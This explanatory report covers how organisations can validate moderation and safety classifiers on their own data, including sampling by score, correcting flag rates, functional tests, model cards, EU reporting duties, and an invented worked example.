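Categories with similar names often don't match. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a moderation classifier adapted to Singapore, mapped other schemes' categories onto its own. "Hate speech, offensive language" from BeaverTails became "insults", and "misinformation" had no counterpart. The football forum would probably find that the developer's definition of toxicity covers rudeness in general, while the forum's rules let fans call a referee useless.

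*When Benchmarks Lie* found that classifiers often do worse on texts from new sources, so a good score on the developer's held-out test set isn't enough to show that a classifier will work in a new setting.

The labelling guide needs a definition, borderline examples and an instruction for posts that make no sense out of context. Two or more people can try it on about 50 posts, compare their answers and rewrite the unclear parts. They should then label the sample separately, without seeing the classifier's scores, and the team should record their disagreements. Some labellers should belong to the groups that get abused on the forum, since outsiders may misread both slurs and jokes.

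### How many posts?

If 1% of posts are abusive, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 abusive posts. Suppose the classifier flags 9 of them. Its recall looks like 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. To estimate a recall of 90% to within 5 points, the team needs this many abusive posts:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

It would have to label about 13,800 random posts to find them.

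Measuring the false positive rate takes far fewer labels. The original 1,000 posts include about 990 harmless ones, which is enough to estimate a rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

Overall accuracy is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to recall, the share of harmful content that a classifier catches. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified 94.1% correctly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't specify a metric. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall.

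### Sampling by score

The team can label fewer posts by using the classifier's scores to focus on those likely to be abusive. It divides the month's posts into bands by score and labels a random sample from each band. It then weights each labelled post by the number of posts in its band divided by the number labelled in that band.

Here is how this might look for the forum if the classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The team doesn't know the figures in the third column.

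| Score | Posts | Abusive posts | Posts labelled | Weight | Abusive posts found | Estimated abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 5,850 | 900 | 500 | 11.7 | 77 | 901 |
| Just below it | 6,150 | 80 | 1,500 | 4.1 | 20 | 82 |
| Low | 88,000 | 20 | 4,800 | 18.3 | 1 | 18 |

The estimated recall is 901 / (901 + 82 + 18), or 90%. The margin of error is about 5 points, the same as with random sampling, but the team has labelled 6,800 posts instead of 13,800. Without the weights, the team would have estimated recall as 77 / 98, or 79%.

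Most of the labels go to low-scoring posts, where the team finds almost no abuse, but skipping those posts can inflate the recall estimate. Suppose the classifier overlooks politely worded racism, and the low band contains 500 abusive posts. Recall is then only 61%, but a team that labelled just the top two bands would report about 92%.

Savings of this size seem realistic. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved nothing. They recommend bands with equal numbers of texts and a small pilot sample in each, which shows where further labels would help most. Using too many bands wastes labels on the pilot. If the classifier that sorts texts into bands is inaccurate or unfair, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, because people supply the labels.

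The method also works with few labelled examples. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier for finding rare passages about wages. Labelling 60 passages from each of ten score bands gave recall estimates with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

Pinterest uses a version without bands, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Across three policy areas, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in samples drawn this way as in samples weighted by views alone.

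Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate worse, because a few low-scoring items then carry very large weights. In Pinterest's simulation, a moderate setting narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, while the most extreme setting produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) found a similar risk on a small breast cancer dataset, where sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Combining score-based sampling with bands did better than either.

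### Groups and thresholds

A team can usually distinguish a false positive rate of 5% in one group of users from 15% in another with about 200 harmless posts from each. If a group writes only a small share of the posts, the team can sample it more heavily and give its posts less weight to match. Comparing recall takes much more work because each group needs its own 138 or so abusive posts, and few teams will manage that for more than one or two groups.

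The same labelled sample lets the team calculate error rates at any threshold. At the current threshold, the classifier holds 5,850 posts a month, or about 195 a day. If the volunteers can read only 70 a day, the forum might raise the threshold until the classifier holds 2,000 a month. Recall might then fall to 70%, with 700 abusive posts among the 2,000 held and another 300 missed. That could be acceptable for a forum that also has a button for reporting posts, but not for one where children would see the missed posts.

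If the team picks the threshold that looks best on its sample, the error rates from that sample will be too low. The team can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one half of the labels and measuring the errors on the other.

### Correcting a flag rate

Some people use a classifier to estimate how common abuse is rather than to catch individual posts. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and derived a formula to correct it. The same formula corrects a judge's success rate.

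Let π be the true share of abusive posts, r the recall, f the false positive rate and q the share of posts that the classifier flags. Then q = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π, and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

If a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 5.85% of posts, then (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%, of posts are abusive.

The correction works only if r and f are right for the texts being classified. Suppose the developer measured r as 90% and f as 5%, but the true rates on the forum are 60% and 10%. If 1% of posts are abusive, the classifier flags 10.5% of all posts. Correcting this with the developer's figures gives (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 6.5%, more than six times the true share.

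When harm is rare, a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. In the first example, an f of 4% instead of 5% would raise the estimate from 1% to 2.2%, and an f of 6% would make it negative. Measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless posts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 negative examples, and its classifier got 3 of them wrong. The measured false positive rate was 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

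That study replaced negative estimates with zero. According to Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, estimates below 0 or above 1 are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one suggests that the borrowed error rates are wrong, so it is better to report it than to replace it with zero.

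If a classifier flags nothing, no formula can recover the true number of defects from its flag rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge reported no defects, although there were some.

Correcting a comparison with borrowed error rates can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, so a single set of rates couldn't fit both models. Fiedler recommends reporting r − f, the denominator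 of the correction, separately for each model.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of r and f. The team labels a random sample of its own posts, measures how far the classifier's flag rate is from the true share in that sample, and applies the difference to all the posts:

estimate = flag rate in all posts + (abusive share of the sample − flag rate in the sample)

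On the forum where the true rates are 60% and 10%, a typical sample gives 10.5% + (1% − 10.5%), or 1%. The method assumes that the labelled posts are a random sample of the posts in question, but not that the classifier is accurate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when both use the same labels.

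For rare harms, though, the basic version can have a larger margin of error than ignoring the classifier, because the classifier's many false alarms add more noise than information. With 2,000 labelled posts in this example, the basic version's margin of error is about 1.3 points, compared with about 0.4 points from counting the abusive posts in the sample.

A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by multiplying the classifier's contribution by a weight λ:

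estimate = abusive share of the sample + λ × (flag rate in all posts − flag rate in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the basic method, and a λ of 0 ignores the classifier. The best value here is about 0.05. Even if the classifier had 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, PPI++ would save only about 13% of the labels. PPI++ saves more when harm is common. In a safety test where 30% of answers are harmful, it would save about 29% of the labels with a judge that has 80% recall and a 23% false positive rate. For a forum with 1% abuse, using the classifier's scores to choose which posts to label is likely to save more than PPI++.

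PPI++ also can't fully correct for a very poor judge. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### Functional tests

A random sample of posts may contain no examples of a problem the team already knows about, such as fans quoting racist abuse to condemn it. A functional test uses short texts written to check how the classifier handles such cases.

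Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known set of such tests for hate speech, after interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. It has 3,728 cases in 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats and misspelled slurs. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". For every case, at least four of five annotators agreed with the label.

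In December 2020, Perspective's "identity attack" score, at a threshold of 0.5, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases. It also correctly classified 98% of harmless swearing, but only 3.8% of negated hate, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die, and 15.6% of posts that quoted hate to denounce it. These results are old, but they show how a single average can hide a fault that forum users would notice every day.

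Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Röttger and colleagues explain, a good result shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. The detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested did well on HateCheck but poorly on random tweets. HateCheck also leaves out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, so it omits many of the cases that moderators find hardest.

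HateCheck's tests don't always suit another language either. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of these languages have no direct equivalents. The football forum would do better to write its own cases, perhaps ten for each known problem, using the names of rival clubs and the chants its users actually post. Swapping one group's name for another in the same sentence is also a simple way to check for bias when there are too few real posts to compare recall between groups.

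### When nobody may read the texts

Privacy rules or contracts sometimes forbid people from reading what users write. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate a guard's errors without labelling any of the texts it screens. They trained a second model on labelled public datasets to predict whether the guard's decision about a text is correct. This model then assesses the guard's decisions about private texts.

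The team tested this on 13 datasets, holding out each in turn. Someone who trusted every Granite Guardian decision would be right 58% of the time on average. The best second model, GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples, correctly judged 84% of the decisions. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, the corresponding figures were 69% and 83%. Because the decisions are yes-or-no, identifying a wrong one also gives the right answer, so these gains partly show that GPT-5.4 was better at classifying the texts than the guards it was checking.

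The second model's confidence is a poor basis for estimating the guard's error rate. Among the versions that gave probabilities, even the best calibrated was off by about 21 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to rank decisions, so that a system can send doubtful ones to a stronger model, but not to estimate a guard's overall accuracy. The method assumes that the guard makes the same kinds of mistake on private texts as on public ones, which is what a local check is supposed to test. The results also varied widely between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 did better than trusting every guard decision on only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on its instructions.

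If the law or a contract allows it, reading the messages of a few hundred users who give permission would provide better evidence, although these users may write differently from those who refuse.

### Adjust, rewrite, retrain or reject

The labelled sample shows how often the classifier is wrong, and reading the errors usually suggests why:

| What the team finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| Abusive posts usually score higher than harmless ones, but there are too many errors of one kind | The threshold |
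| A policy-prompted guard enforces a rule the forum doesn't have, or misses one that it does | The written policy |
| Abusive and harmless posts get similar scores, although the labellers agree about them | The classifier, through retraining |
| The labellers often disagree with one another | The labelling guide, before anything else |
| Nothing brings the errors within the limits set at the start | The tool, or the job it does |

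Adjusting the threshold takes minutes, so it makes sense to try that first. It won't help if the classifier misses a whole kind of abuse, because those posts score no higher than ordinary ones. Rewriting the policy works only for guard models that follow it, and the ones in Bloomberg's financial tests largely did not.

Retraining needs the most labels but can improve a classifier the most, as it did for toxicity detectors on code reviews. The team needs separate posts for training and for the final check, and it needs to retest the classifier on the harms that the old version caught.

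A classifier that fails at one job may still be useful for another. If it flags too many harmless posts for a forum to remove flagged posts automatically, the forum could still use the scores to decide which posts its volunteers read first.

### After launch

A classifier's flag rate can stay the same even when the share of abusive posts and the classifier's recall both change. For example, if the share of abusive posts doubled from 1% to 2% while recall fell from 90% to 47.5%, a classifier with a constant 5% false positive rate would flag 5.85% of posts both before and after.

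The team can detect changes in the classifier by scoring a fixed set of posts after every update, and changes in what people write, such as new slang or a new target, by labelling a fresh sample every month or so. The team should also repeat the check when the forum changes its rules, because the old labels may then be wrong.

Pinterest measures violations daily and sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers. If the measured share of violations jumps, the company relabels the same items and has experts examine those that most affect the estimate before treating the rise as real. Dobi and colleagues explain that when violations are rare, labelling errors tend to push the estimate up.

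### What a small organisation can afford

The full check costs less than a charity or volunteer forum might expect. Labelling 6,800 posts at 30 seconds each takes about 57 hours. At the £16 an hour that Röttger and colleagues paid their annotators, this would cost roughly £900, or £1,800 with two people labelling every post. Specialists such as doctors or lawyers would cost much more.

Much smaller checks can still rule out a bad tool. The Deepset detector flagged 82.4% of harmless texts, so testing it on ten of them would have exposed the problem. One person can label 300 posts in two and a half hours. If all 300 are harmless and the classifier flags none, its false positive rate is probably below 1%. A small check can't establish that recall is high when abuse is rare. An organisation with 300 labels can therefore reasonably use a classifier to help its moderators find abuse, but it has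 no basis for telling users that unflagged posts are safe.

Language models can do some of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut Pinterest's cost per label by about 95%, with accuracy within about 3% of human reviewers'. But Pinterest first tested the model against labels from its own policy experts, and a small organisation would also need some human labels to test its model. The labelling model may also miss the same coded insults that the classifier misses, which would make the classifier's recall look higher than it is.

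Organisations with similar users and rules, such as two newspapers, could share a labelled sample, and each check only a few dozen of its own texts against it. An organisation that can't do even that can still reduce the harm from mistakes by using the classifier to warn people or hold posts for review instead of deleting them.

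## How developers state what a classifier is for

A team has less to check for itself if the developer has published which uses it tested and how well the classifier did in each. The usual place for this information is a model card.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages of documentation with every model they release. Under "intended use", the developer lists the uses and users it had in mind, along with uses that are out of scope. The out-of-scope field, modelled partly on warning labels for food and toys, should cover related uses that someone might plausibly try, and name a more suitable model if there is one. A good entry is concrete, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

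The developer presents the evidence in the rest of the card. It lists the factors likely to affect performance and the factors it tested, and explains any differences. It breaks results down by group, gives confidence intervals where possible, and explains its choice of threshold.

One of the two example cards, for Perspective's toxicity model, rules out "fully automated moderation" and judgements about specific individuals. It also compares two versions of the model. The first did badly on sentences containing "gay" or "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so readers can see that the old results no longer apply.

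Even this card has no results for the real comments that moderators read, although supporting moderators is the first use it lists. Its only test used a version of Dixon and colleagues' template sentences. Its metric doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't help a site choose one either.

In the out-of-scope field, a developer may list one use because the classifier did badly in tests and another because nobody tested it. In medical terms, the first use is contraindicated and the second is off-label. Readers need to know the reason for each listing, because an untested use may be worth validating locally.

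Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they also recommend outside audits. Automation may make this problem worse. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to list out-of-scope uses and suggest alternatives. A language model could write a plausible list for almost any classifier, even if nobody had tested it for any of those uses.

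### Six classifiers compared

The table summarises what the developers of six widely used classifiers have published.

| Classifier | Languages | Kinds of text | Threshold | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | English and seven others | Prompts and answers, with or without images | None given | Numbered release, downloadable |
| ShieldGemma | English | Prompts and answers | Results at the best threshold, which isn't stated | Three sizes, downloadable |
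| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects | Prompts and answers | Strict or loose mode | Three sizes, downloadable |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | None listed for classification | Any text, under the user's policy | Depends on the policy's wording | Two sizes, downloadable |
| OpenAI moderation | "Forty languages", not listed | Text and images | Scores and a yes-or-no flag | Dated version or "latest" |
| Perspective | 18 | Comments | 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the use | No choice |

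A list of supported languages is little evidence of how well a classifier performs in any of them. If Qwen3Guard's training data includes all 106 languages outside the 13 with the most examples, those 106 have about 630 examples each on average, compared with about 317,000 for Chinese. Perspective supports Hindi, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

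Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reports that the classifier caught 69% of harmful answers in English and an average of 43% in seven other languages. It gives no separate figures for German or Thai, so the average could hide large differences. The false positive rate was also lower outside English, at 3% compared with 11%. Raising the cut-off for flagging an answer would lower both rates in the same way. If the scores for harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, these rates imply that the classifier separates the two almost equally well in English and in the other languages. A German-language service might therefore catch more harmful answers by lowering the cut-off, but the card doesn't explain how to do this.

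OpenAI published scores by language for gpt-oss-safeguard, but they come from exam questions that the model answered in a chat. OpenAI states that this test does "not directly assess performance during content classification". OpenAI's bias test also used question answering. A model could avoid stereotypes in its answers and still flag harmless posts in one dialect more often than in another.

None of the documents for Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma or OpenAI's moderation service gives current error rates for different groups of speakers. Google says only that ShieldGemma "met internal guidelines" on fairness. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the service may be biased against some groups and describes how extra training examples helped an earlier version.

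Performance figures can also be hard to interpret. Google reports ShieldGemma's "optimal F1", the F1 at the best threshold, so a user would need labelled texts to find that threshold again. ShieldGemma's model card also lists OpenAI's moderation service with an optimal F1 of 0.254 on ToxicChat and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.588. These figures are incompatible, because a classifier whose best F1 is 0.254 can have an area of at most about 0.32. The 0.254 probably came from a fixed threshold, which would make ShieldGemma's lead look much larger than it was. ShieldGemma had an F1 of 0.69 to 0.73 and an area of 0.78 to 0.81 on the same test, so its lead was smaller when measured by area.

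### Exclusions and versions

Developers say much more about what their classifiers can do than about where not to use them. Perspective's exclusions are among the clearest. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard isn't meant for chatting with end users. Meta describes several limitations of Llama Guard 4, such as difficulty with defamation and election claims that require current knowledge, but doesn't list excluded uses. The model's licence makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using it.

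Google's statement of intended use for ShieldGemma is so general that it hardly limits anything. It describes a "safety content moderator" for user inputs, model outputs or both. Google uses the same sentence for ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images.

According to OpenAI's moderation guide, when a developer requests scores together with an answer, the service checks the arguments an AI agent sends to a tool and the tool's output, but not the tool's name or description. The guide also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and it advises developers to treat scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

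A statement of scope also has to identify the model it describes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation service and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. Its information sheet is dated June 2026, but the test results come from datasets available in September 2024. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls Llama Guard 4 a "drop-in replacement" for two earlier models. The software may be interchangeable, but in Meta's own test, recall outside English was two percentage points lower than with Llama Guard 3, so users can't assume that the error rates stay the same.

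### Ten requirements for a measuring tool

Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective's history to draw up ten requirements for the tools that researchers use to measure harmful language. Five are technical:

- Reproducibility: record the model, data and metric behind every result, and give each version a permanent name.
- Validity: state what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where that stops applying.
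- Contextuality: let the tool take account of who is speaking, who the target is and what came before.
- Uncertainty: make the score reflect how much people agree about a text.
- Multilinguality: validate each supported language and report its results separately.

The other five concern governance:

- Independence: keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates.
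- Transparency: open the weights, training data and annotation rules to outside audit.
- Legitimacy: define the construct with the communities it affects, and preserve their disagreements.
- Accountability: have independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish what they find and what changed as a result.
- Sustainability: spread the funding so that the tool survives if one funder leaves.

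Most of these requirements apply to any measuring tool, but contextuality is specific to abusive language. Some requirements also conflict. Recording who wrote a post and whom it targets may help a classifier recognise a reclaimed slur, but it also means holding more personal data about people already vulnerable to abuse. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this but don't estimate what the whole programme would cost.

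They conclude that no "available classifier satisfies" both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify, for example, inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity through its training data. They also fault OpenAI's moderation service for offering only a "latest" version, and say users of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma rarely keep proper records of the prompts that define harm.

The conclusion is probably too strong on reproducibility. OpenAI's reference page *Moderations* lists a dated version as well as the "latest" one. A researcher can also download Llama Guard, save the exact weights and prompt, and repeat the measurement years later. The conclusion is better supported on validity, since none of the documents for Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma or OpenAI's service specifies the limits of the evidence. Hartmann and colleagues discuss only a few classifiers and didn't test them against the requirements,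 so a smaller project might meet both.

Other evaluation projects already have some of this governance. EleutherAI's evaluation software gives every test a version number, which contributors raise when a change would affect results. Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta, moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing.

### When the user defines harm

The developer of a policy-prompted guard can't fully state what the classifier measures, because each user supplies a definition. ROOST, a non-profit that works with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, presents this as a way for organisations to set their own standards. This helps a forum whose rules match no developer's list of harms, but the forum also becomes responsible for showing that the guard applies those rules correctly.

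OpenAI's model card *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* says that because the model takes a written policy as input, it "generalizes across products and use cases with minimal engineering". The software may need little work, but each new policy still needs its own validation, because even a small change in wording can change which posts are allowed.

OpenAI's user guide recommends that policies define key terms, include examples of content that does and doesn't violate them, and avoid vague words such as "usually". Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, and that adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly. The guide also suggests testing a revised policy with the model before launch. This shows which posts would be labeled differently, but a team needs human labels to know whether the changes are improvements.

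OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. A moderator could therefore see a convincing explanation for a decision that the model reached another way.

The larger model's score of 46.3% is also easy to misread, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score 47%. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of policies or the accuracy for each, so a forum with a single rule can't tell from this score how well the model would do.

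Because the guard is slow and expensive to run, OpenAI recommends using a smaller classifier to choose which texts to send to it. The forum then has to validate the two together, because a harmful post that the smaller classifier misses never reaches the guard.

In its guide, OpenAI describes Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as having fixed definitions of harm, unlike its own model, whereas Hartmann and colleagues say that users supply the definition in a prompt. Both descriptions are partly right. Users can change ShieldGemma's definition by changing the written guideline it is given, but Google tested it on four types of harm, so the results don't cover a new definition. Google also warns that the model is "highly sensitive" to how users describe their principles, and it raised many false alarms when Bloomberg's researchers added financial risks to its instructions.

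### Duties under European law

In the European Union, Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online services to report at least once a year on how they moderate content. If they use automated tools to do this, they must state the tools' precise purpose and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official EU language.

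The duty falls on the platform, even if another company built the classifier. A platform that used Llama Guard 4 in German and Italian would have to produce its own figures, because Meta publishes only an average across languages. The Act doesn't prescribe a metric, so two platforms' figures may not be comparable. If one platform based its error rate on successful appeals against removals, the rate would leave out every harmful post the classifier missed.

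The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A broad marketing claim could widen the official purpose of a system covered by the Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that cover their intended purpose, their accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

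Content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably don't apply to most safety classifiers. But the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a toxicity classifier built for news comments could become high-risk if an employer used it to rate staff messages for performance reviews.

Under Article 25, the employer would then take on the duties of a provider. The original developer would normally have to help by supplying information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so the date may have changed.

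### Do users follow the statements?

Some developers state what their classifier is for. Perspective's project site, Conversation AI, advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". In line with that advice, the Talk commenting system sends high-scoring comments to a human moderator.

Advice about thresholds seems easier to overlook. Jigsaw recommended a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers who use Perspective to filter training data, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), which filters training data, removes everything that scores above 0.5 by default. Users can change the setting, but many people keep defaults, and someone who installs the filter may never read Jigsaw's advice.

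Good documentation can even encourage use in a new setting. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, used Perspective to grade language models instead of newer detectors that might be better but were "largely unproven", because researchers had studied Perspective closely and its limitations were well known. That is a sensible reason, but most of what people knew about those limitations came from comments written by humans, and HELM applied Perspective to text written by machines.

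*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) argued that Perspective was unlikely to give meaningful scores for generated text that differed substantially from comments in length, topic or style. HELM published its models' outputs, which allowed Pozzobon and colleagues to rescore them later.

These cases show that a warning can fail, but not how often. Hartmann and colleagues describe papers that used toxicity scores to measure hate speech or incivility without acknowledging the mismatch, but they don't count those papers. Safer defaults would probably help more than longer model cards. For example, a classifier could return "not validated" instead of a score for text in an untested language.

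### A worked example

The scope statement for Parley 2.1, an invented classifier for news sites, could begin: "Parley finds comments that abuse a person, or a group because of a trait such as race or religion. It helps moderators decide what to read first. It does not detect false information, threats of self-harm or rudeness without a target. All results are for version 2.1 at a threshold of 0.70, which we chose using separate data. Two moderators labelled each comment, and a third settled disagreements. We collected the comments from March to May 2026."

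The evidence would follow in a table, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Use | Evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting English news comments for human review | 12,000 random comments, 240 abusive. Recall 85% (80–89%), false positive rate 2% | Supported on sites with similar readers and rules |
| Deleting English comments automatically | Same sample. 235 of 439 flagged comments were harmless | Do not use: more than half of deletions would be mistakes |
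| Sorting Spanish news comments | 6,000 random comments, 120 abusive. Recall 58% (49–67%), false positive rate 2% | Do not rely on it to find abuse |
| English comments that mention a religion or ethnic group | 900 harmless comments, 54 flagged: 6% (5–8%). Too few abusive ones to estimate recall | Expect more false alarms; recall unknown |
| English comments that quote abuse to condemn it | 200 written test cases, 62 flagged: 31% (25–38%) | Have a person read these before acting |
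| Other languages, chatbot answers and agent records | None | Untested: validate locally before use |

Parley isn't ready for either a Spanish newspaper or a chatbot company to use. The newspaper has evidence that Parley misses about four in ten abusive comments, so it should look for another tool or ask for a retrained version. The chatbot company has no evidence either way, but a few hundred labelled answers might show whether Parley is worth testing further.

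The advice on deletion also depends on the threshold and the base rate, so the developer should publish the raw counts as well as its recommendation. If users send in the results of their own checks, the developer can add rows to the table, including for uses where Parley failed.
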